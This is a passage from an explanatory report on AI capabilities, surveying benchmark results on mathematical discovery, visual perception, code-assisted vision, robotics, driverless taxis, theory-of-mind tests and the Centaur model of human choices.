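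LeCun's formula failed as a forecast because it assumes that a system never corrects a mistake. Models now learn to check their work and abandon bad approaches. LeCun can reply that systems which generate and compare many candidate answers are no longer pure language models, a distinction he made to Manyika. He has also changed what he says about mathematics. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that the method behind language models works very well for mathematics and programming because these involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. If he is right, a good deal of reasoning can develop without much understanding of the physical world.

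These two results don't show that it can develop from text alone, because leading models usually train on images too. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model that takes in only text, is better evidence because it reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Advanced mathematical reasoning therefore does not require sensory training, unless reading counts as a sense. However, the people who wrote the training text had senses, so the model may have inherited something from their experience.

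Whether the 2026 results involved Zahavy's jump depends on which part of the work one considers. A finished proof is a deduction from axioms that mathematicians already accept, and Zahavy had granted that language models could learn deduction. Neither result added a new axiom, so he can argue that neither required a jump.

Finding a proof takes more than deduction, though. To disprove the Poincaré conjecture, the model had to find particular spaces and a way to show that they were exotic. The axioms don't specify which spaces to try. No one could have seen or touched these spaces, although mathematicians often use pictures of lower-dimensional shapes as a guide. Similarly, the AI model Fable helped to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026)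 that it was quick to verify but very unlikely to have been found by brute force.

Like manipulative abduction, these discoveries produced objects that nobody had described before. But a mathematician or a computer can check a proof as soon as it exists, whereas Einstein finished general relativity in 1915 and had to wait until 1919 for astronomers to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. The discoveries are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI can only recombine what people have written, but weaker evidence about whether it could propose a new principle of physics that can't be checked quickly.

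Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested testing this more directly by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. If the system learned from text alone and succeeded, Zahavy would be wrong about the need for a body. A failure would be harder to interpret, because almost no physicist alive in 1911 arrived at the theory either.

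## How well AI systems interpret what they see and act on it

Most leading models now accept images, so researchers can test what they see instead of asking what a system could learn without seeing. The results are very uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answers about four-fifths of a set of university-level questions about diagrams and other pictures, but it failed every time researchers asked it to follow a rope through its crossings.

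### From pixels to tokens

Suppose you give a model a photograph of a tray of eggs, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. The details vary between models, but a typical sequence is:

1. Software shrinks the picture, say to 1,120 by 840 pixels.
2. It cuts the result into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 80 × 60 = 4,800 patches. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.
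3. A network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, adding information about where the patch lies and what the other patches contain.
4. The system merges each block of four neighbouring patches, which leaves 1,200 vectors.
5. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words.
6. The language model receives these 1,200 visual tokens together with the question, and writes its answer one token at a time.

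Some systems cut a large picture into tiles and encode each tile separately. Whether a model does this affects how much it gains from a sharper image. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that the number of visual tokens rose steeply with image size in Alibaba's Qwen models but hardly changed in the InternVL family.

A vision-language model can lose or overlook visual detail at several stages. Shrinking a photograph can reduce a crack two pixels wide to about half a pixel, and the crack may vanish. Many vision encoders learned by matching pictures with captions, which rarely mention which way a crack bends, so their training did little to make them retain that information. The language model may also fail to use the detail it receives.

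In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) think the main problem is that models compress a shape into something like a verbal description before reasoning about it. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* illustrates this with the exact curve of an outline, which is harder to put into words than a red car on a road.

Visual tokens are long lists of numbers rather than words, and they can hold much more than a sentence does. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that although a model encodes an image only once, it can shift its attention from one visual token to another as it reasons. Only experiments can show how much detail a model loses.

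The order of training may matter too. Developers have often added images only after a model handled language well. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes training on text and images together, and reports that this improved the model's handling of both.

### Puzzles that people find easy

Chen and colleagues based their test, BabyVision, on children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development. Its 388 items include finding the odd one out among 49 tigers and choosing the shadow that belongs to a penguin. The researchers discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. In January 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%.

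Models tended to do better when they could state a rule. ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 got 70% of the rotating patterns right. Models had the most trouble counting stacked blocks when some were hidden behind others. Gemini got 20.5% of these right, and the adults made no mistakes.

Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the items to 80 children. The Decoder describes a chart in which three-year-olds score about 40%, Gemini about 45% and six-year-olds about 65%. The comparison is rough because all the children came from one school population, but the scores don't support the paper's claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly.

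The researchers tested three image generators on 280 adapted questions that required them to answer by drawing, such as by circling a difference or tracing a route. If the only difficulty were putting shapes into words, these systems should do well. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 18.3%, and none of them solved any mazes. Image generators have weaknesses of their own, so the results don't refute this theory, but they don't support it either.

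Zhang and colleagues built their test, ActiveVision, around tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly and can't be done from a short description of it. For example, to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, a person goes over it bit by bit and remembers which parts are done. The test has 17 tasks of three kinds: scanning a whole picture, following a path, and comparing fine details in different places. For each item, a program draws random shapes or curves, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene, in which tangled loops might become ropes on driftwood.

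In July 2026 the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 items (10.6%) without tools. It solved no items in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three items. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per item. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% when the researchers left out the picture.

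The models undercounted, and they missed a larger share as the true number rose. When they had to list what they passed along a path, they usually went wrong at the first or second step. On two tasks that involved finding the differences between paired pictures, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest reasoning settings.

Nine correct answers out of 85 are compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 19%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. Under the strict scoring, one wrong label in a long sequence makes the whole answer wrong. The tests took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

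*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested that model on a much larger set of 2,876 questions. One asks how many eggs three trays can hold. Each question had to be clear, have a single answer that the picture alone supported, and be impossible to answer from the text. Three people also had to answer it correctly, working independently. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions in at least one of three tries, just ahead of Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra scored only 27.5% on counting, which was still the best of the eight models tested.

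After checking the questions with people, Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered reliably. This selection lowers models' scores, so GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't show that it lacks a third of human vision. Questions were also kept only if people answered them correctly, so people's perfect score isn't an independent measurement of human skill. None of the eight models tested was a Claude or Gemini model.

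Other features of the test make the score look better than it would in practice. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on each try, then

P(at least one correct in three) = 1 − (1 − p)³.

A model that was right 30% of the time on every question would score 65.7%. Real models are almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on others, so GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on a single try is between about 30% and 65.6%. That rate matters to a farmer who relies on one count per tray.

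GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart, 58.0% on reading text in difficult images and 31.7% in the category that includes counting. The first score suggests that a newer model, at least, often does retain fine visual detail.

People find some visual tests hard too. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures in which a word, an animal or a face emerges only when the viewer takes in the whole, such as a phrase blended into a landscape or an animal reduced to a few black spots. Eleven models averaged 18.7% and the best scored 29.7%, although the models averaged 78.4% at naming animals in ordinary photographs. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of the items. Someone who misses a third of these figures can still cook, drive and do science, so this skill is a poor candidate for a requirement of general intelligence. Pu and colleagues suggest using the gap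 to tell people from bots on websites. On 16 trial puzzles of this kind, people succeeded 66% of the time and three models 21%.

### Seeing the evidence without using it

Some failures occur after the information has reached the language model. In a recent experiment, 30 volunteers and 16 models answered questions about objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, shown from two opposite sides. The best models beat the volunteers at judging whether an object would fit into a container and whether it had a column above a certain height. But when asked for the number of blocks of each colour, where one wrong number made the whole answer wrong, people were right 93.3% of the time and the best model 7.2%.

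Qwen3.5-27B got 3% of these answers right. The researchers trained a simple program to read the counts from the visual tokens entering the language model, and it was right for 65% of the objects. The tokens therefore contained the counts, but the language model was failing to read them. When the researchers trained the language model on 800 examples and left the vision encoder unchanged, Qwen's score rose to 68.6%.

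The retrained model had learned to count the blocks, but it often failed to use this skill to answer a related question. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35% of the time from the pictures alone and 74% of the time when it also received its own counts as text.

At least for coloured blocks, then, the tokens contained most of the necessary detail from the pixels. This helps developers, because they can train a language model to use information it already receives. The tokens may not contain enough detail about irregular outlines and winding lines, which the researchers did not test.

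AI systems also mishandle ambiguous questions about pictures, much as they do the unclear requests discussed earlier. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures that contained several cars. On the larger of two sets of pictures, every model gave a single answer at least 95% of the time. When told to list the possibilities first, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the ambiguity properly in 89% of cases, but the other four models did so in only 15% to 45%. They often listed several cars correctly and then chose one anyway.

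Dai and colleagues then marked the objects in the pictures and told the models to inspect them and judge whether the question had one answer before deciding how to respond. Each of the five models handled 87% to 91% of the ambiguous questions properly and still answered almost all the clear ones. The marks alone had made little difference to four of the models. Most of the problem was therefore in how the models decided, and better instructions largely fixed it.

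Larger models and sharper images fix some of the other errors. Zhao and colleagues tested 26 Qwen and InternVL models, whose language networks ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on four collections of high-resolution images. They describe the share of wrong answers, L, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/R^β.

N is the size of the language network and R is the number of visual tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain however large N and R became. α was typically 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for Qwen, so doubling the size of the language network would cut the term A/N^α by about 12% for InternVL and 34% for Qwen.

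They also tracked individual questions through each series of models. In 31% of cases, the series averaged less than 20% accuracy across all its model and image sizes, and the largest set-ups did hardly better than the smallest. The skill a question required explained more of the remaining error than the type of picture did. E was almost zero for reading text and identifying objects in most types of picture, but 78% for reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes.

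These floors apply to models trained in a particular way. All 26 are older and smaller than the current leading models, and some of the questions that models keep getting wrong as they grow may have wrong answers in the key. The experiment with blocks shows that a few hundred well-chosen examples can achieve what extra size does not. The scaling results are good evidence that size alone won't fix every visual error, but they do little to show that the errors are permanent.

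### Writing code in place of looking

A model that can't count the eggs in an image by looking at it can write a program to count them. The program might turn every egg-coloured pixel white and the rest black, then count the separate white areas. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published scores on its product site for several models with and without the use of the programming language Python (Kimi, 2026). The table gives Moonshot's percentages for Claude Fable 5 and the model's ActiveVision scores from Zhang and colleagues.

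| Test | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (charts from scientific papers) | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions) | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| ZeroBench (hard picture puzzles, up to five tries) | 23.0 | 46.0 |
| ActiveVision | 3.5 | 50.6 |

Code helps most where the model's unaided vision is weakest. The other two coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested on ActiveVision also improved greatly. GPT-5.5 reached 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 24.7%. They did best at comparing details, because a program can cut out a shape and measure it. Following paths was much harder. Of 25 such items, GPT-5.5 solved one, Opus 4.8 solved three and Fable 5 solved ten. None of the agents could count tangled loops.

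The agents were also slow, taking 12 to 15 minutes per item, while a person needed about half a minute. Each item cost between $2.74 and $7.63 to run.

A system with poor vision can't reliably check the tools it uses to compensate. The agents' programs often broke down on realistic textures. In one maze, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent inspected the result and accepted it, although a person would have noticed the mistake at a glance.

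Still, programs of this kind work well on clean images. A packing plant can fix a camera above the trays and keep the lighting steady, which removes most of the shadows and clutter. The difficulty of a practical task such as counting eggs therefore depends heavily on whether someone controls the scene.

### How quickly visual tests fall

Older tests once seemed to show equally basic weaknesses. MMVP, published in January 2024, consists of questions about pairs of photographs that people can easily tell apart. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 39%, compared with 96% for people. Two and a half years later, Zhang and colleagues described MMVP and two other 2024 tests, MMStar and CV-Bench, as largely saturated. When ZeroBench began in early 2025, every model scored zero on its 100 puzzles.

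Scores on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, rose from 56% for GPT-4V in late 2023 to 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro two years later. Some of this success had little to do with interpreting the pictures. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% without seeing them.

Scores on BabyVision appear to have risen fastest. According to Kimi, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% with Python by July 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9%. Six months earlier, the best published score was 49.7%, but that model didn't use Python, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better vision. Developers could also have trained on similar material. The test questions are public, and Chen and colleagues collected another 1,400 examples of the same kinds to study the effect of training.

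GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on BabyVision with Python, but 37.6% on ActiveVision when it could write code. Both tests involve counting, tracing and comparing, so whatever raised its BabyVision score didn't carry over well to the unfamiliar pictures in ActiveVision.

Given this record, the low scores on ActiveVision probably won't last long. But researchers keep finding simple visual tasks that earlier tests missed. A model that does well on a saturated test may still fail to see much that is obvious to a person.

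### From computer screens to kitchens

Many jobs require a system to act on what it sees and then look again. Models are already fairly good at this on a computer screen. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether they can complete tasks in ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for that model, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Screens suit language models because they contain a lot of text and most buttons stay in place until someone clicks them.

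The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 require more exploration, because a system has to act to discover the rules and the goal, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect best score shows that it can do this very well. However, the games use grids of coloured squares, which a program can pass to the model as numbers, so they test exploration and planning more than vision.

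A robot has to locate objects with its own sensors. Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, treated movements as another kind of text, dividing each part of a movement, such as how far to raise the gripper, into 256 steps and representing each step with a token. The same network could then learn from both web pages and recordings of robots. In situations its robot training had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

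Newer models produce short bursts of smooth movement instead of one token at a time. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on chores such as putting dishes in a sink, in homes that were not in its training data. Performance improved as the training data covered more homes. With data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. Later that year, the company had robots learn from practice and human corrections, which roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and assembling boxes.

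These results suggest that more varied data and practice can help AI systems work in unfamiliar places, though only on a short list of chores. The 12% success rate on real household tasks reported in 2026 is probably a better guide to what a householder could expect.

LeCun's point about accumulating errors applies better to long chores than it did to mathematics. A robot can often retry a missed grasp, much as a model can correct a faulty proof, but it can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping an egg.

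### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence that machines can perceive and act safely among people. Waymo runs them in several American cities. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and co-authors compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

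The researchers worked for Waymo, but the differences are large and the company has to report its crashes to the federal government. The figures are less informative about deaths alone, because at the US rate of about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, one would expect only 0.7 deaths over the distance in the study. The data end in January 2025, and Waymo has since driven much further and expanded to new cities.

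Unusual situations still cause trouble. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, which American law forbids when children are getting on or off. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the taxis stopped in the street. Waymo said that its cars could handle dark signals but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that so many requests came in at once that replies were slow. The second failure, at least, seems to have involved decision-making more than perception.

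Waymo's cars can drive safely even though general-purpose models fail to trace a rope, partly because the cars combine cameras with radar and laser scanners, which measure distances directly. They also use detailed maps of the areas they serve, and their developers have spent years on this one job. Driving rarely requires an exact count of the objects in a crowded scene, and a car can often slow down when a scene is unclear. It also doesn't have to handle objects, unlike a kitchen robot, which has to handle almost everything it uses.

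## Human psychology: inferring and predicting what people think and do

A driverless taxi approaching a crossing has to predict whether a man at the kerb will step into the road. It may be able to do this from his position and speed alone, without inferring what he believes. But deciding to save a criticism of a colleague until after a meeting requires you to realise that she would otherwise think you were showing her up in front of the boss, and to foresee that she would be annoyed.

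Tact depends on three abilities: attributing mental states to people, predicting what they will do, and using both to act well with them. A person or machine can have one without the others. The taxi predicts what people will do without attributing mental states to them. A parent may know exactly what a teenager believes and still fail to predict what he does next, and plenty of people can tell that a friend is about to cry and then say the wrong thing. Most tests of AI systems cover attribution, probably because it is the easiest to measure with multiple-choice questions.

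### A false-belief task, step by step

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced what became the standard test of attribution. In one version, Maya puts a box of eggs in the fridge while her flatmate Tom watches. After she leaves for work, Tom moves the eggs to the cupboard. Maya comes home wanting an omelette, and the person taking the test has to say where she will look for the eggs.

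Maya will look in the fridge. To work this out by thinking about her, you separately track where the eggs are and where she thinks they are. You update her belief only when she sees or hears about a move, and you predict her action from that belief. Children under about four typically point to the cupboard, as if everyone knew what they know.

A second-order task concerns a belief about a belief. Suppose Maya comes back for her keys and sees Tom through the window as he moves the eggs, but he doesn't notice her. To work out where Tom thinks Maya will look, you have to keep track of where the eggs are, where Maya thinks they are, and where Tom thinks Maya thinks they are.

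| Event | Where the eggs are | Where Maya thinks they are | Where Tom thinks Maya thinks they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya puts the eggs in the fridge while Tom watches | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| First-order story: Tom moves them while Maya is away | Cupboard | Fridge | Fridge |
| Second-order story: Maya secretly sees him move them | Cupboard | Cupboard | Fridge |

The test uses a false belief because if Maya had moved the eggs herself, anyone who knew where they were could answer correctly without thinking about her. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, cite two conditions for a valid test. The other person's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and no simpler process should be able to produce the right answer. The egg story meets the first condition but not really the second, because the rule "name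 the first place in the story" also gives the fridge. Much of the argument about language models has been over whether they rely on rules like that.

### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children solve. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text.

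Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied within weeks by changing the stories slightly. In one standard task, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. He argued that evaluators should give failures like this more weight than a high average score, since someone who understood why the original answer was right would not fail this way.

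Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used a much stricter test. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task included variants in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered every variant correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

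Also in 2024, James Strachan and co-authors gave a wider set of tests to language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat the human average on false beliefs, hints and irony, but did badly at recognising a faux pas. In one story, a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew who had bought the curtains, GPT-4 tended to answer that this wasn't clear from the story. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 almost always answered correctly, so it could make the inference but tended not to commit to it. Llama 2, a weaker model, beat people on the original faux pas questions only because it tended to answer that characters didn't know.

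Some of these tests had been public for years, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. When Zhuang Chen and co-authors wrote a new set of questions, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

Ullman's alterations are also harder to interpret than they first seemed. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2025 study in which Zhiqiang Pi and co-authors examined the models' mistakes on the altered tasks. When the researchers spelled out what an alteration implied, such as that the woman could see the popcorn, many of the mistakes disappeared. The models could often represent her belief but had failed to work out what she would see. This is still a failure to predict a person, but it comes as much from poor reasoning about objects as from poor reasoning about minds.

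### Newer models on new stories

De Haan and colleagues gave psychological tests to several models that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude. All of these solved every first-order and second-order false-belief story. Grok 3 mini, a smaller model, made the only error when it mixed up what two characters knew in one second-order story.

Because Ullman's examples are now public, De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new stories, two for each of seven kinds of alteration Ullman had used. On five kinds, Claude got full marks when it reasoned first and 70% when it didn't. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed there were shoes inside, then corrected itself when asked why. They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach,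 but doesn't give them a new kind of ability.

Nearly every model failed on the other two kinds of story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude reasoned that this was "a classic false belief task" and that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is in plain view on top of the suitcase, so he would see it as he came in. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake with the transparent bag three years earlier. The study had only two stories of each kind and no human scores for comparison, so it can't show how common the problem is. Some people might well make the same mistake when reading quickly.

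Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a much larger test, *CogToM*. They adapted 46 kinds of task, most from developmental psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. The oldest scored around 50%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On questions about emotions, desires and non-literal remarks, most results were between 80% and 95%.

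On questions about what another person perceives, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models that do worse than guessing are probably making a consistent mistake, such as describing a scene from the wrong side. Tong and colleagues had the models answer without written reasoning, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness* suggests that this lowered their scores. GPT-5.1 may also have had an advantage because it helped write the items, although people checked and revised them.

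Both studies suggest that models know a good deal about feelings and wishes but much less about who can see what. People often write about feelings but rarely mention that a flower on a suitcase is visible from the door. Improving models' spatial reasoning may therefore raise these scores more than improving their understanding of psychology.

### Answering a question and dealing with a partner

A model that correctly reports what someone believes may not use that information to predict or judge what they do. In 2024, Yuling Gu and co-authors wrote short stories in which a character lacks an important fact. In one, Mary picks up a sealed tube of crisps in a supermarket, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. When asked whether such characters knew the fact, GPT-4o was right about 96% of the time. But it correctly predicted what they would do next, such as pay for the crisps, only about half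 the time. When asked whether they had behaved reasonably, it was right about 15% of the time, because it judged characters unreasonable for not acting on things they couldn't have known.

Matthew Riemer and co-authors made a broader version of this criticism in the same year. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that person. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Riemer's experiments a model could be good at predicting and bad at adapting, like a person who can explain that his opponent always plays rock but keeps playing scissors. Some models failed to adapt even to partners who followed a very simple strategy.

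*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference directly by asking models to create beliefs. Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room when she is in the lobby. The model can send Ava to the break room while Liam is there, send Liam out, and then move Ava to the lobby. The researchers set 600 tasks like this, each with up to three goals, in settings ranging from a hospital to a wedding. For every task they also wrote a story in which the goals came true and asked the models questions about it. For the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, the table gives the percentage that each model passed.

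| Model | Answering questions about the story | Making the story happen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

The four stronger models perform similarly when answering questions but very differently when acting, which supports Riemer's criticism. GPT-5 is an exception. It achieved the goals in 74 of the 102 tasks in which it had got a question wrong, so its answers were a poor guide to what it could do. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have helped.

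Forty people also attempted the tasks and did better than every model except GPT-5. The comparison isn't exact, because the people had passed two easier tasks to qualify and worked with a drag-and-drop picture instead of text. Their success rate also varied less between settings, by about one percentage point compared with nearly five for GPT-5. However, the characters in this study always go where the model sends them and never get suspicious or bored.

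Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game that requires each player to think about the other. It relies on Schelling points, which are choices that people can converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" and win only if they pick the same one. The best choice depends on who knows what:

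- If both know who the other is, they should pick "stitches", which suits both jobs.
- If only the tailor knows who the other player is, both should pick "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can work that out.
- If neither knows, both should pick "bicycle", because it has nothing to do with either of them.

Among 14 models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected almost every time in the first two conditions. When only one player had the information, most of the other models succeeded in 20% to 30% of games, usually because the better-informed player didn't consider that the other lacked the information. When neither player knew, nearly all the models failed unless the instructions told them to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini struggled without that instruction. Typically, at least one player picked the word for its own job.

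These percentages are rough, since each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and instructions. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, so most models did better than chance but not by much. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only leading model in the study, and most of the others were small. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people. Many people might fail the last condition too, or reason that a list containing "scalpel" probably means the other player is a surgeon. Two players who guessed each other's jobs this way could reasonably settle on "stitches", which the researchers would not count as the expected answer.

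### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Psychologists usually build a separate mathematical model for each kind of behaviour, such as gambling or remembering lists. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many kinds with a single language model called Centaur. They collected records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, and rewrote each record as text. A typical passage gives the amount a slot machine has just paid the participant, followed by the participant's next choice.

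The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it to predict only the choices. They left the original network unchanged and added a set of adjustable values equal to 0.15% of its size. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

They scored each model by the average negative log-likelihood of the choices people really made:

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log p(cₜ)

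Here T is the number of choices, and p(cₜ) is the probability the model gave to choice cₜ before seeing it. A lower score is better. Computing e^(−NLL) converts the score back into a typical probability. Centaur's score of 0.44 for people whose data it had not seen corresponds to 64%. The table gives this probability for several tests, including two that changed a familiar experiment and one that used an unfamiliar kind of experiment.

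| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options, after training on two or on more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. Its lead on familiar experiments is only seven percentage points, but Centaur is one model that covers a very wide range of tasks. In a game where participants had to guess other players' moves, it predicted guesses about human players far better than guesses about an artificial player.

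### What Centaur's critics found

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. If someone picks the left-hand slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the right-hand one 45 times, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule played on its own, it would never switch machines. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur play whole experiments by itself, feeding its own choices back to it.

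In a slot machine task like this one, Centaur adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

The two groups disagree about a third experiment, which tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining turns did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. The groups measured different things, so both results could be right, but Centaur isn't a reliable stand-in for a human participant.

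Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned whether Centaur understands the experiments at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer J. Centaur did worse than with the real instructions but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It beat them on two even when given only the sequence of past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

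The deletion test is good evidence for this. The instruction to answer J is weaker evidence, because in the transcript that followed, the participant often chose something else. A good predictor should ignore an instruction that the participant is plainly not following.

Centaur also lacks some human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics pointed out it can recall far more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who ran some of these tests, argues that Centaur's internal workings are too unlike ours to teach us about human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar objection, calling Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

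Those are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less to someone who only wants to predict whether a colleague will be annoyed, since a forecast can be useful even if the system doesn't reach it the way a person would. But a system that relies on patterns in its data is likely to fail when people's circumstances change, which is often when a forecast would be most useful.

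### Forecasting new experiments and particular people

General-purpose models can forecast the results of some experiments without special training. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and co-authors collected 70 survey experiments on large samples of Americans, which tested, for example, whether a message changed people's views on a policy. They asked GPT-4 to predict how each group would respond. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. However, GPT-4 exaggerated the size of the effects, and its forecasts were much less accurate for a second collection of very large studies, some of which measured real behaviour.

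Group averages are easier to predict than individuals. Li and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3, given Americans' demographic details, closely reproduced the political attitudes of groups. To predict individuals, Joon Sung Park and co-authors (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

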